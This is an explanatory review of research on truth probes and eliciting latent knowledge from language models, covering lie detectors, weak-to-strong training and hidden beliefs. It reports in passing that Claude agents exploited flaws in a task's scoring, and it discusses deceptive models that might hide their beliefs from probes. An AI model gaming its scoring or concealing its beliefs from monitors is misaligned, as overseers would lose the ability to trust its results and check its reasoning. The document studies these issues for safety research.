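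One reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have seen all the evidence. The owner of the diamond, watching perfect footage of a photograph, is certain the diamond is safe. Burns replied that researchers can choose the questions, and should choose ones on which people clearly have no opinion. Once they had identified the right feature with those questions, they could apply it to the vault. The reader accepted this but added that a deceptive model might learn to keep its real beliefs out of its activations whenever it was not in training.

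Later experiments suggest a different weakness, which is overconfidence about matters of opinion. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several probes and prompting methods on a mixture of school mathematics and political opinions. A mathematics solution is right or wrong, but a claim about what government ought to do has no agreed truth value, so a good method should give it an intermediate score. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones quite well, but every method that worked without labels for the task was nearly as confident about politics as about mathematics. On a measure where 50% would mean that scores were equally spread for both subjects, none of these methods reached 60%.

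If a probe can be confident about a question that has no answer, its confidence on a question people can't answer is weak evidence that it has found the model's knowledge. The probe may instead be detecting whether the sentence sounds liberal or conservative. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing mathematics with politics is artificial, and their model, Llama 3.1 70B, was not superhuman at either. Burns's proposal could still work if researchers could exclude other features that produce confident probes, but they would need more than one deciding fact to do so.

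### How simply does a model represent truth?

Paul Christiano, replying to Burns in the comments, thought the choice between labelled and unlabelled methods mattered less than Burns believed. He saw the core question as how simply a model represents truth. If truth lies along a single direction in the activations, then reporting it is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in ARC's report, and a probe fitted with labels should find it about as easily as one fitted without them. Both kinds of method would struggle if truth has no simple representation.

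Christiano did not find Burns's argument about prediction very convincing here. He agreed that a model would in some sense represent whether superhuman statements are true, but the important question for him was whether reading that representation is simpler than using everything the model knows to produce whichever answer scores best in training. He saw less reason to expect a model to represent claims in ordinary language very simply when it understands things that people don't. He was most concerned about models whose training no longer ties their beliefs to human writing, and he wanted to know whether such methods work on programs that learn Go without any human text.

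Even so, Christiano thought it more likely than not that truth stays simple "at least for some time past human level", and called testing this a key priority. Burns, whose estimate was 75% to 80%, wondered whether they disagreed much.

Both pictured a model that passes human level once. In an uneven system, the period Christiano described starts at a different time in each subject. In the previous section's hypothetical research job, the AI system's best skill was four standard deviations above human level by the time its worst skill reached human level. Suppose that truth stays simple up to three standard deviations above human level and then becomes tangled. An even system would start the job well below that point, but the uneven one would already be past it in its best subject, and a probe's success in all the other subjects would not reveal this.

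Uneven training also partly eases the problem, because models tend to be furthest ahead of people in subjects with reliable checks, such as mathematics and code. Those checks can supply many labels for a probe.

Automatic checkers solve only part of this problem. A system that proves thousands of theorems may also develop a sense of which conjectures are worth attempting, which a proof checker doesn't grade. Models also pick up superhuman abilities while learning to predict text, without a grader and without anyone setting out to teach them. Developers may not know which of these abilities a model has, so they may not know where to test the probe.

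### From easy questions to hard ones

Experimenters can simulate the problem by fitting a probe on easy questions and testing it on harder ones whose answers they withhold. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models they had trained to give wrong answers.

Mallen and colleagues trained copies of eight small base models on twelve sets of questions, with a separate copy for each model and set, 96 in all. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, then tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's prompts. This tested whether the probes still worked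 when the questions were harder and the model no longer answered truthfully.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, averaged 0.79. For comparison, a probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered

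(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap between them, or 75% before rounding. Two things were encouraging. The probes mostly kept to Alice's correct answers in Bob's prompts, at least in the middle layers, and recovery improved as the base models became more capable.

Contrast-consistent search did worse, recovering 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on the easy questions and only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, including the hard ones. This weakens one of the main reasons to use a method without labels, which is that developers can fit it directly on questions they cannot answer.

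Bob is also a much easier test for a probe than a human simulator would be. His mistakes follow one short rule, which the model learned in a brief final stage of training, whereas human beliefs appear throughout the text a language model is trained on. Every question in the study had a known answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that testing probes on questions that human experts can't answer is impractical, because nobody would have a correct answer to compare with the probe's.

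In several of the question sets, "hard" meant hard for another language model. Because AI abilities are so uneven, these may not be the questions that people would fail to label. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an unsettled debate about training whole models. Some researchers found easy examples almost as good as hard ones for teaching hard tasks, while others found hard examples better. The paper notes that many of these studies divided examples only coarsely into easy and hard.

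The 2026 results on probes are less favourable. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi kept the subject fixed and increased only the number of steps needed to judge a statement. A simple statement places one city in one country, while a harder one says that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Knowing where each city is gives a model all the facts it needs for both, but it has to count to judge the harder one.

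In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, little better than guessing. A probe fitted on lists of five scored 0.82 on them. So the truth of the harder statements was still fairly readable, but along a direction that fitting on the easier ones did not find. The pattern was similar in arithmetic, where probes fitted on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

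This complicates Christiano's question, because a simple representation of truth isn't enough if developers can fit a probe only on easy statements and the direction changes as statements get harder. They would need labels for the hard statements to find the right direction, and they don't have them. However, the models had at most nine billion parameters, and a larger model might count five cities as easily as it recalls one. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the drop.

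Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe on Marks and Tegmark's simple number comparisons and applied it to harder material. It distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones surprisingly well on Llama 3.1 70B, with an AUROC of 0.87, but reached only 0.67 on the 8B model. No other method without labels for the task exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. Developers will usually have many examples of safe behaviour and few of sabotage, so this result favours fitting on easy labelled questions over fitting without labels.

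The same study shows how easily human opinion can mislead these methods. For each mathematics problem, Canavan and colleagues provided a right and a wrong solution, picked one at random, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with it. Although the character's opinion was unrelated to the truth, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five. Farquhar and others had found in 2023 that contrast-consistent search could detect a character's view instead of the correct answer, and the newer study extended this finding to a wider range of methods. With statements by politicians, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt contained a question about accuracy.

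Canavan and colleagues noticed these failures because they had the answers. They warn that on tasks people can't judge, a method could fail without anyone noticing until the consequences became obvious.

### Weak teachers and strong students

OpenAI examined the same problem in training. In the 2023 weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels. If the large model learned to copy the labels, mistakes included, it would do no better than the small one. But if the labels drew out abilities it already had, it could approach the performance it would reach with correct labels. The measure was again the share of the gap recovered, here the gap between the small model's score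 and the large model's score when trained on correct labels.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to train them spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by how much depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: median up from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
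| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; above 40% for some narrow gaps | Going through models of intermediate size: clear gains, largest for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Further training on unlabelled text: some improvement, but well short of the ceiling |

On the language benchmarks, the student did better when it was rewarded for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In chess, a small-scale version of bootstrapping worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on. This result gives some support to premise 3 of the bootstrapping argument, but the same procedure brought only small gains on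 the language benchmarks and none on preferences.

The weak result on predicting preferences is troubling because that task is the most like open-ended judgement. It is also the task with immediate practical importance, since developers use predicted preferences to train chatbots.

Burns and colleagues identified two ways in which their experiment was easier than the real problem. First, their students had probably never learned to imitate small language models, and larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes. A future model will have learned to imitate people very well, so it may copy human mistakes more readily. Second, the students had read text by people who could do all these tasks, so the right answers resembled things they had seen. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. Both differences matter more in subjects where the model is superhuman.

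Researchers have since used AI to work on the problem itself. In 2026 Anthropic gave two of its researchers seven days to improve on known methods, using a student of 4 billion parameters and a teacher of half a billion. They recovered 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then spent five more days on it, or 800 hours of combined work, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The 97% figure comes from one chat dataset and very small models, and Anthropic also found that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways it had not foreseen. According to The Decoder, the gains vanished in production. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns when to trust the weak teacher's labels, and includes chess puzzles among its tests.

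These methods train a model, while a truth probe leaves the model unchanged. But a probe faces the same obstacle, because one fitted to flawed human labels can reproduce the errors in those labels, as a student model can reproduce its teacher's.

### Chess knowledge that people did not have

In the experiments so far, someone always knew the answers beforehand. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became superhuman by playing against itself, without studying human games, so some of its knowledge may be new to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of this knowledge in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

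They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that correspond to concepts, and kept the ones that were both new to human chess and possible to teach. They then picked positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, then tried new puzzles. The share of moves that matched AlphaZero's rose for all four:

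| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The average rose from 24% to about 47%. The study had only four participants, and matching AlphaZero is not quite the same as playing well, though AlphaZero is a much better player than any of them. Still, the study is good evidence that some superhuman knowledge has a simple form inside a network, and that people can learn it once they see it. People can check what they have learned, so teaching them could make human labels possible again for part of a superhuman subject.

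It also supports Burns's worry about language. Schut and colleagues could find a concept and demonstrate it with example positions, but AlphaZero contains no sentences that a truth probe could classify. Because they kept only teachable concepts, their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn, and that knowledge matters most for safety.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the layers of a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level represent human concepts such as control of the centre. Early layers represented these concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive the network's best play.

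This could be a sign that human concepts fade as a network becomes skilled, which would count against Christiano's odds. A milder explanation is that deep layers have to choose a move, and may discard a description of the position once they have used it. A probe can read an earlier layer, as truth probes generally do. But if the network reaches its superhuman conclusions only in the deep layers, the probe would be reading the position as people see it, before the network had worked out anything they would miss.

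### Testing a probe beyond human labels

In some subjects, a source other than human judgement can supply the correct answer even after the model has outdone every human expert. An uneven AI system reaches superhuman level in those subjects early, so researchers can test probes there before anyone has to rely on them elsewhere.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues came close to such a test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They showed a model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators got only 60% right on 100 test pairs, but the bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers were on record. The task resembles the diamond in the vault because the question is simple and the model can interpret evidence that is too subtle for people.

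Their method has the model label the examples itself. It searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy for the model to predict from all the others and no two contradict each other, as "A is the man's post" and "B is the man's post" would for the same pair. In symbols, it looks for labels that maximise

U = αP − I

where P measures how well the labels predict one another, I counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The result was 80% accuracy, as good as training on the true answers. With 100 test pairs the human figure could be off by about ten points, which still leaves a clear difference. Human labels, by contrast, did not bring out the model's full ability, as anyone worried about human simulators would expect.

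Wen and colleagues also showed when the method fails. They invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance at matching this reader's preference, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to it. The method can bring out a concept only if the concept is already prominent in the model. "Written by a man" evidently is, but "this plan is safe, although every expert would say otherwise" may not be.

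This experiment tested prompting and fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what a probe of the activations would have found. The OpenAI study used chess puzzles with known solutions, but it also trained the model instead of probing it, and its weak labels came from small models, not people. None of the experiments described here fitted a truth probe to human judgements and then scored it against a source more accurate than human experts.

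Chess engines would make it straightforward to test whether a probe tracks the truth or expert opinion. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 positions, ask strong players whether White is winning in each, and use an engine to determine the correct answers. The players judge 900 positions correctly and 100 incorrectly. A probe that tracks expert opinion perfectly will be right 90% of the time, and so will a probe that tracks the truth but makes random mistakes in a tenth of cases. Their overall accuracy is the same, but on the 100 positions the players misjudged, the opinion-tracking probe gets none right and the truth-tracking probe gets about 90.

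To interpret the result, researchers would need to confirm that the model evaluates these positions better than the players do, since otherwise it has no superhuman knowledge to find. They should also fit a second probe on the engine's verdicts, as Mallen and colleagues did with correct labels, to measure how much of that knowledge a probe can read. If the second probe succeeds on the disputed positions and the first fails, the model had the knowledge and the first probe missed it because it was trained on human labels.

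Formal mathematics would allow a similar test. A long machine-checked proof contains many intermediate claims, most of which nobody has examined individually. Researchers could alter some of them, keep the altered versions that a proof checker can refute, and ask mathematicians to judge each claim quickly, whether original or altered. The claims they get wrong would play the same role as the disputed positions in chess. The model's training date also matters. "The Jacobian conjecture is true" was a hard statement for a model trained before July 2026, but a later model may have read that it is false, in which case a correct probe reading would show only recall.

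Forecasts avoid this problem if the events happen after the model's training data ends. The model cannot know the outcomes, so the probe's scores have to be judged as probabilities. About 80% of the statements that the probe scores at 0.8 should come true, and when the probe and experienced forecasters disagree sharply, the probe should be closer to the outcome more often. Forecasts can also test more kinds of hard-to-check judgement than chess or proofs can. For example, nobody can grade a model's research taste directly, but the probe can score the statement that a particular experiment will replicate as the model reads it, and researchers can run the experiment within a few weeks to check.

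## What does a probe report where the model is worse than people?

Developers have plenty of labels in subjects where people outperform the model, such as judging the layout of a scene from a picture. But a truth probe should detect what the model believes, and a model that is bad at a subject has many false beliefs about it. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe will give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score. ARC's direct translator would make the same mistake, since it reports what the model believes.

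A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret where the model is worse than people. Suppose a model has true beliefs about 800 of 1,000 statements and false beliefs about the other 200. A probe that reads every belief correctly will match the true labels 80% of the time. A probe that misreads a fifth of the beliefs of a model that is never wrong will also match 80% of the labels. If a developer adjusts the first probe until it matches 90% of the labels, it will more often identify which statements are true, but it will misreport the model's beliefs about at least 100 of them.

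A probe fitted to true labels can reverse a model's mistakes, so its output can be accurate without matching what the model believes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares this to taking stock tips from an uncle who is always wrong. Someone who reverses every tip will make excellent forecasts. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes, and he invests his own money quite differently.

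### Wrong beliefs, missing beliefs and unused beliefs

A model that gives a wrong answer may have a wrong belief. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested three leading models on computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks. One question was whether a pink cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, but the cube is closer to the camera. The cube is actually 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so it would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

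Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above. In GPT-5.5's maps of medium-difficulty scenes, the ratio of depth to width was about 61% of the true ratio, which is what copying positions directly from the picture would produce. Its wrong answers are therefore consistent with a wrong representation of the layout. A perfect probe would read that representation and give "the cube does not fit" a high score.

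The models' activations may contain more than the maps they output. In two small open models, a linear probe recovered the objects' true positions about as well as a calculation from exact pixel measurements, while the models' own maps lost most of the depth. The models may have had a better layout than they drew, or the probe, which Dan fitted to the true positions, may have computed the layout from cues the models never combined.

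A model may also have no settled belief. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) a list of an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position. The model accepted every proposal. On paths of four to six moves, a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.58, little better than guessing, so the model held almost no information about the answer that the probe could read. On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the probe could not identify them by their appearance.

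Finally, a model may have a correct belief but fail to use it in its answer. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, asked models which of two overlapping shapes was in front. Many open models answered some of these questions correctly when asked directly, but wrongly after reasoning step by step. Most often they wrote a false sentence about the shapes and then gave the answer it implied. In three models, a probe applied at the word that stated the relation still recovered the true order with 88% to 93% accuracy. Zhang fitted the probe on cases where the models had written the same claim, so it could not simply be detecting what they had written.

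*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) describes a similar failure in seven models, which chose wrongly when the answer options included an extra spatial term. A probe fitted on questions the models had answered correctly recovered the true relation in 99.8% of these errors. The probe's accuracy fell to 13.7% when a blank image replaced the picture, so the information came from the picture.

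A probe is most useful when the model has the right information but doesn't use it, because the probe can show that the model's answer contradicts that information. If the model believes its wrong answer, the probe will reproduce the error. If the model has no belief on the question, the probe will still produce a score, and someone has to decide what that score means.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

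Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, because the models only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* by distinguishing a system's goal from its means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, but experiments are needed to find out whether models do track it.

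A probe can match the truth on a test set and still fail on other statements, as Azaria and Mitchell's probes did on statements containing "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt those probes on a larger model, accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

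More varied training data would help with negation, but would do less to separate truth from common belief, since researchers can label only settled claims. Requiring consistency does not separate them either. For any statement *x* and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(*x* and P(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not P(*x*)) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the consistency term of contrast-consistent search as well as a probe for truth can.

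Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means that it is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence means that it is logically consistent and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence. Uniformity means that the same method can read it across subjects. Use means that the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, when it produces text.

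The accuracy standard helps least where a model is weak, because nobody can assume that its beliefs there are true. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest establishing a method on true beliefs first, then extending it to systematic errors. In subjects where the model is weak, researchers therefore have to judge a probe mainly by the standards of uniformity and use.

Researchers can change a representation to test whether a model uses it. For example, when a model is deciding what to carry in the rain, pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make it more likely to choose a newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's probes passed a simple test of this kind, but Zhang found that pushing activations along the depth probe's direction produced no net gain in accuracy. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) likewise says there is only thin evidence that hallucination probes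 find causally important directions.

Calling Zhang's finding an unused belief is therefore partly a matter of interpretation. The models used information about depth when they answered directly, which is a reason to call that information a belief. But the probe may have detected a different representation of it from the one the models used.

It can also be unclear whether a probe detects the model's belief or that of a character it is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many failed, particularly when true and false answers came from the same character.

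A proper test of a belief detector needs models whose beliefs researchers have established by other means. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. These beliefs showed up in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. An AI judge that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney's verification method favoured beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

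### Why a probe can be confident about nothing

An ordinary truth probe has no way to report that a belief is missing. It converts its weighted sum of activations, *s*, to a score of

1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If *s* is 3, the score is 0.95, whatever caused the activations to add up to 3. A sentence about the ant's position may get a high score because it resembles true sentences in some irrelevant way.

Contrast-consistent search makes this worse by rewarding confidence. Suppose a model considers a statement 60% likely. A probe that reports 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16. Reporting 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards the extremes even though the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such a probe can at best show whether the model leans towards true or false, not how confident it is.

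One remedy is a probe with a third category, such as the one introduced in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which sorts statements into true, false and neither. A statement is "neither" if the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either it or its negation. With both thresholds set at 0.8, for example, the 60% statement would be "neither". Developers could test such a probe on claims about which no model could have a reasonable belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars.

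### Do models represent the limits of their knowledge?

A third category works only if something inside the model distinguishes ignorance from knowledge. As Villuri and colleagues recount, Kadavath and others provided early evidence of this in 2022 by showing that models can estimate the probability that their own answers are correct. One way to get this estimate is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it gives to the word "True".

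Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked at whether a model's activations distinguish names it knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a feature for known names, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names.

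These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, it refused nearly every question and declined to discuss even a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models. Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about the person.

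Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used 12,293 factual questions to study two kinds of error. A model may guess that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland because it knows nothing about her, or place Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, despite knowing a lot about him, because the two names often appear together. To separate these errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the error came from a learned association with the name.

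| Result for Llama 3 8B | Guesses without an association | Errors from a strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong answers | 7,381 | 1,406 |
| AUROC of probes separating them from correct answers | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Refusals after training the model to refuse that kind of error | 82% | 33% |

Probes can therefore often detect that a model has nothing to recall, but they have much more trouble detecting that what it recalls is wrong. A probe that reads belief should behave this way, since a false belief may look the same as a true one inside the model. Errors of association are most common on popular subjects, where users may be least suspicious. Some of these errors may not be beliefs, because a model that completes a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" might still choose Honolulu if given both options.

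*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports strong detection overall. Its best probe beat the best method based on repeated sampling by at least 0.367 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the sampling methods scored at most 0.633 and were weak baselines. A probe can also score well overall but still detect errors of association poorly.

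Probes may also rely on how an answer looks. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out logical conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. *HALP* (2026) avoids this problem by probing vision-language models before they write anything, using 10,000 questions about images. Even then, a probe may detect only that a question is hard. In Villuri and colleagues' task, four simple measures of difficulty predicted success better than any probe applied before the answer began.

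A model's words can be a poor guide to such internal signals. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model trained on classical Chinese. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet it expressed more uncertainty on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, because classical authors used expressions of uncertainty as a matter of style.

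### Facts that never reach the answer

Some apparent ignorance is a failure to produce an answer that the model could recognise. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its activations. If the probe gives a higher K than every output-based method tested, Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden knowledge.

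One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers included two correct ones and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking answers by how likely the model was to write them placed the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

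Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

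The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

Villuri and colleagues think that much supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" every time when tested on whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was also usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the relative probability.

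A misplaced cut-off cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged, and K depends only on the order. The two studies also tested different tasks, recalling an obscure manufacturer in one and checking an argument in the other. Both suggest that a model's answers can make it look weaker than it is, and that developers should check its output probabilities before concluding that a probe has found something hidden.

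### Weak steps in strong chains

A model's weaknesses may be harmless when a person looks at the right step and can catch the mistake. Anyone who sees Dan's blocks from above can tell that the cube fits. But an automated researcher would mostly hand over the end of a long chain of work, and the weak step might be in the middle.

Suppose an AI system misreads a chart and concludes that the worse of two methods has the lower error. It then writes excellent code and a careful argument for that method. Reviewers who check only the code and the argument will find nothing wrong. A probe will also give a high score to the false claim that this method has the lower error, because the system believes it.

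In a chain of ten independent steps, nine of which succeed 99.5% of the time and one only 80%, the whole chain succeeds

0.995⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 76%

of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise this only to 80%. A person who caught and corrected every failure of the weak step would raise it to about 96%, but would have to know which step to check.

Dan's benchmark contains a short chain of this kind. Given the objects' coordinates and exact definitions of the relations, the three leading models answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. When they worked from pictures at low reasoning effort, they answered 76% to 86% correctly. They could reason about a layout but often failed to recover it from a picture. A "true" or "false" answer doesn't reveal that failure, so Dan could examine it only by asking for maps.

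Models do not always correct an early mistake in later steps. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs, swapping left and right. When seven open models answered directly, mirroring changed their answers by an average of 69.6 percentage points. When Zhang kept the reasoning the models had written about the original photograph, the effect fell to 3.4 points. In 125 cases that reasoning contained a false relation, and the models never used the image to correct it.

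The best models are less vulnerable to this. In a similar test with rendered shapes, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the image when it contradicted what they had written. Three other commercial models, which Zhang ran with reasoning switched off, followed their own text instead. Checking again can help only if the original evidence is still available and the model reads it correctly the second time.

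Better tools don't guarantee a correct reading either. Dan gave Claude Opus 5.5 a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. When the whole task was to outline objects, the model could do it almost exactly, but on the true-or-false questions the tools reduced its tendency to be misled by appearances by only about a quarter. Asking another AI system to review the work may not help if that system has the same weakness, as all three models did with the pink cube.

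## Does a probe fitted in one subject work in another?

Developers can fit a truth probe only in subjects where they have the answers. With an uneven AI system, they would fit it on something like geography or school arithmetic, then use it on computer security or biochemistry, where the system may know more than they do. If one direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones in every subject, labels from the easy subjects are enough. If each subject has its own direction, developers need labels in the subjects where they have none, and premise 2 of the bootstrapping argument fails wherever the system is superhuman.

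Moving a probe to a new subject is different from moving it to harder questions within the same subject. Harder questions can make a probe fail even when the facts are familiar. A subject in which a system is superhuman would probably involve both changes. Most of the experiments below change the subject or the task, but many don't hold difficulty constant.

### Two directions and the angle between them

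Take a model's activations for many statements about geography, and draw an arrow from the average false statement to the average true one. Do the same for chemistry. A probe fitted on geography measures how far a statement lies along the geography arrow, so in chemistry it picks up only the part of the chemistry arrow that points the same way. If the chemistry arrow has length *d* and the angle between the two arrows is φ, the gap between true and false that the probe picks up is

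*d* cos φ

Suppose that *d* is three times the standard deviation of the scores within each group, that this spread is the same in every direction, and that the scores follow bell curves. The probe's AUROC in chemistry then depends only on the angle:

| Angle between the arrows | Cosine | Gap, in standard deviations | AUROC in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
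| 80° | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −1 | −3 | 0.02 |

At 90°, the probe performs no better than chance. At 180°, it ranks almost every false statement above the true ones, and developers without chemistry labels could not tell this failure from success.

A probe can also fail when the arrows line up perfectly. If chemistry statements as a group lie further along the arrow than geography statements, a cut-off chosen on geography may classify every chemistry statement as true. The AUROC would still be 0.98, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

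### Evidence for a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark found several of these angles in Llama-2, a family of open models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction.

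A shortcut could explain the opposite directions. A probe can sort "larger than" statements fairly well by whether the first number is big, but the same rule gives wrong answers for "smaller than" statements. As with negated statements, fitting a probe on both kinds of statement removes the shortcut. In the two larger models, probes fitted this way scored above 95% on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that the statements are true or false, so this is good evidence for a shared direction.

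Fitting a probe on one kind of statement did not find that direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published results with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement. When it was fitted on "larger than" statements, the word classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probe got 7% right in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the word classifier's result, and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter model, which is close to guessing.

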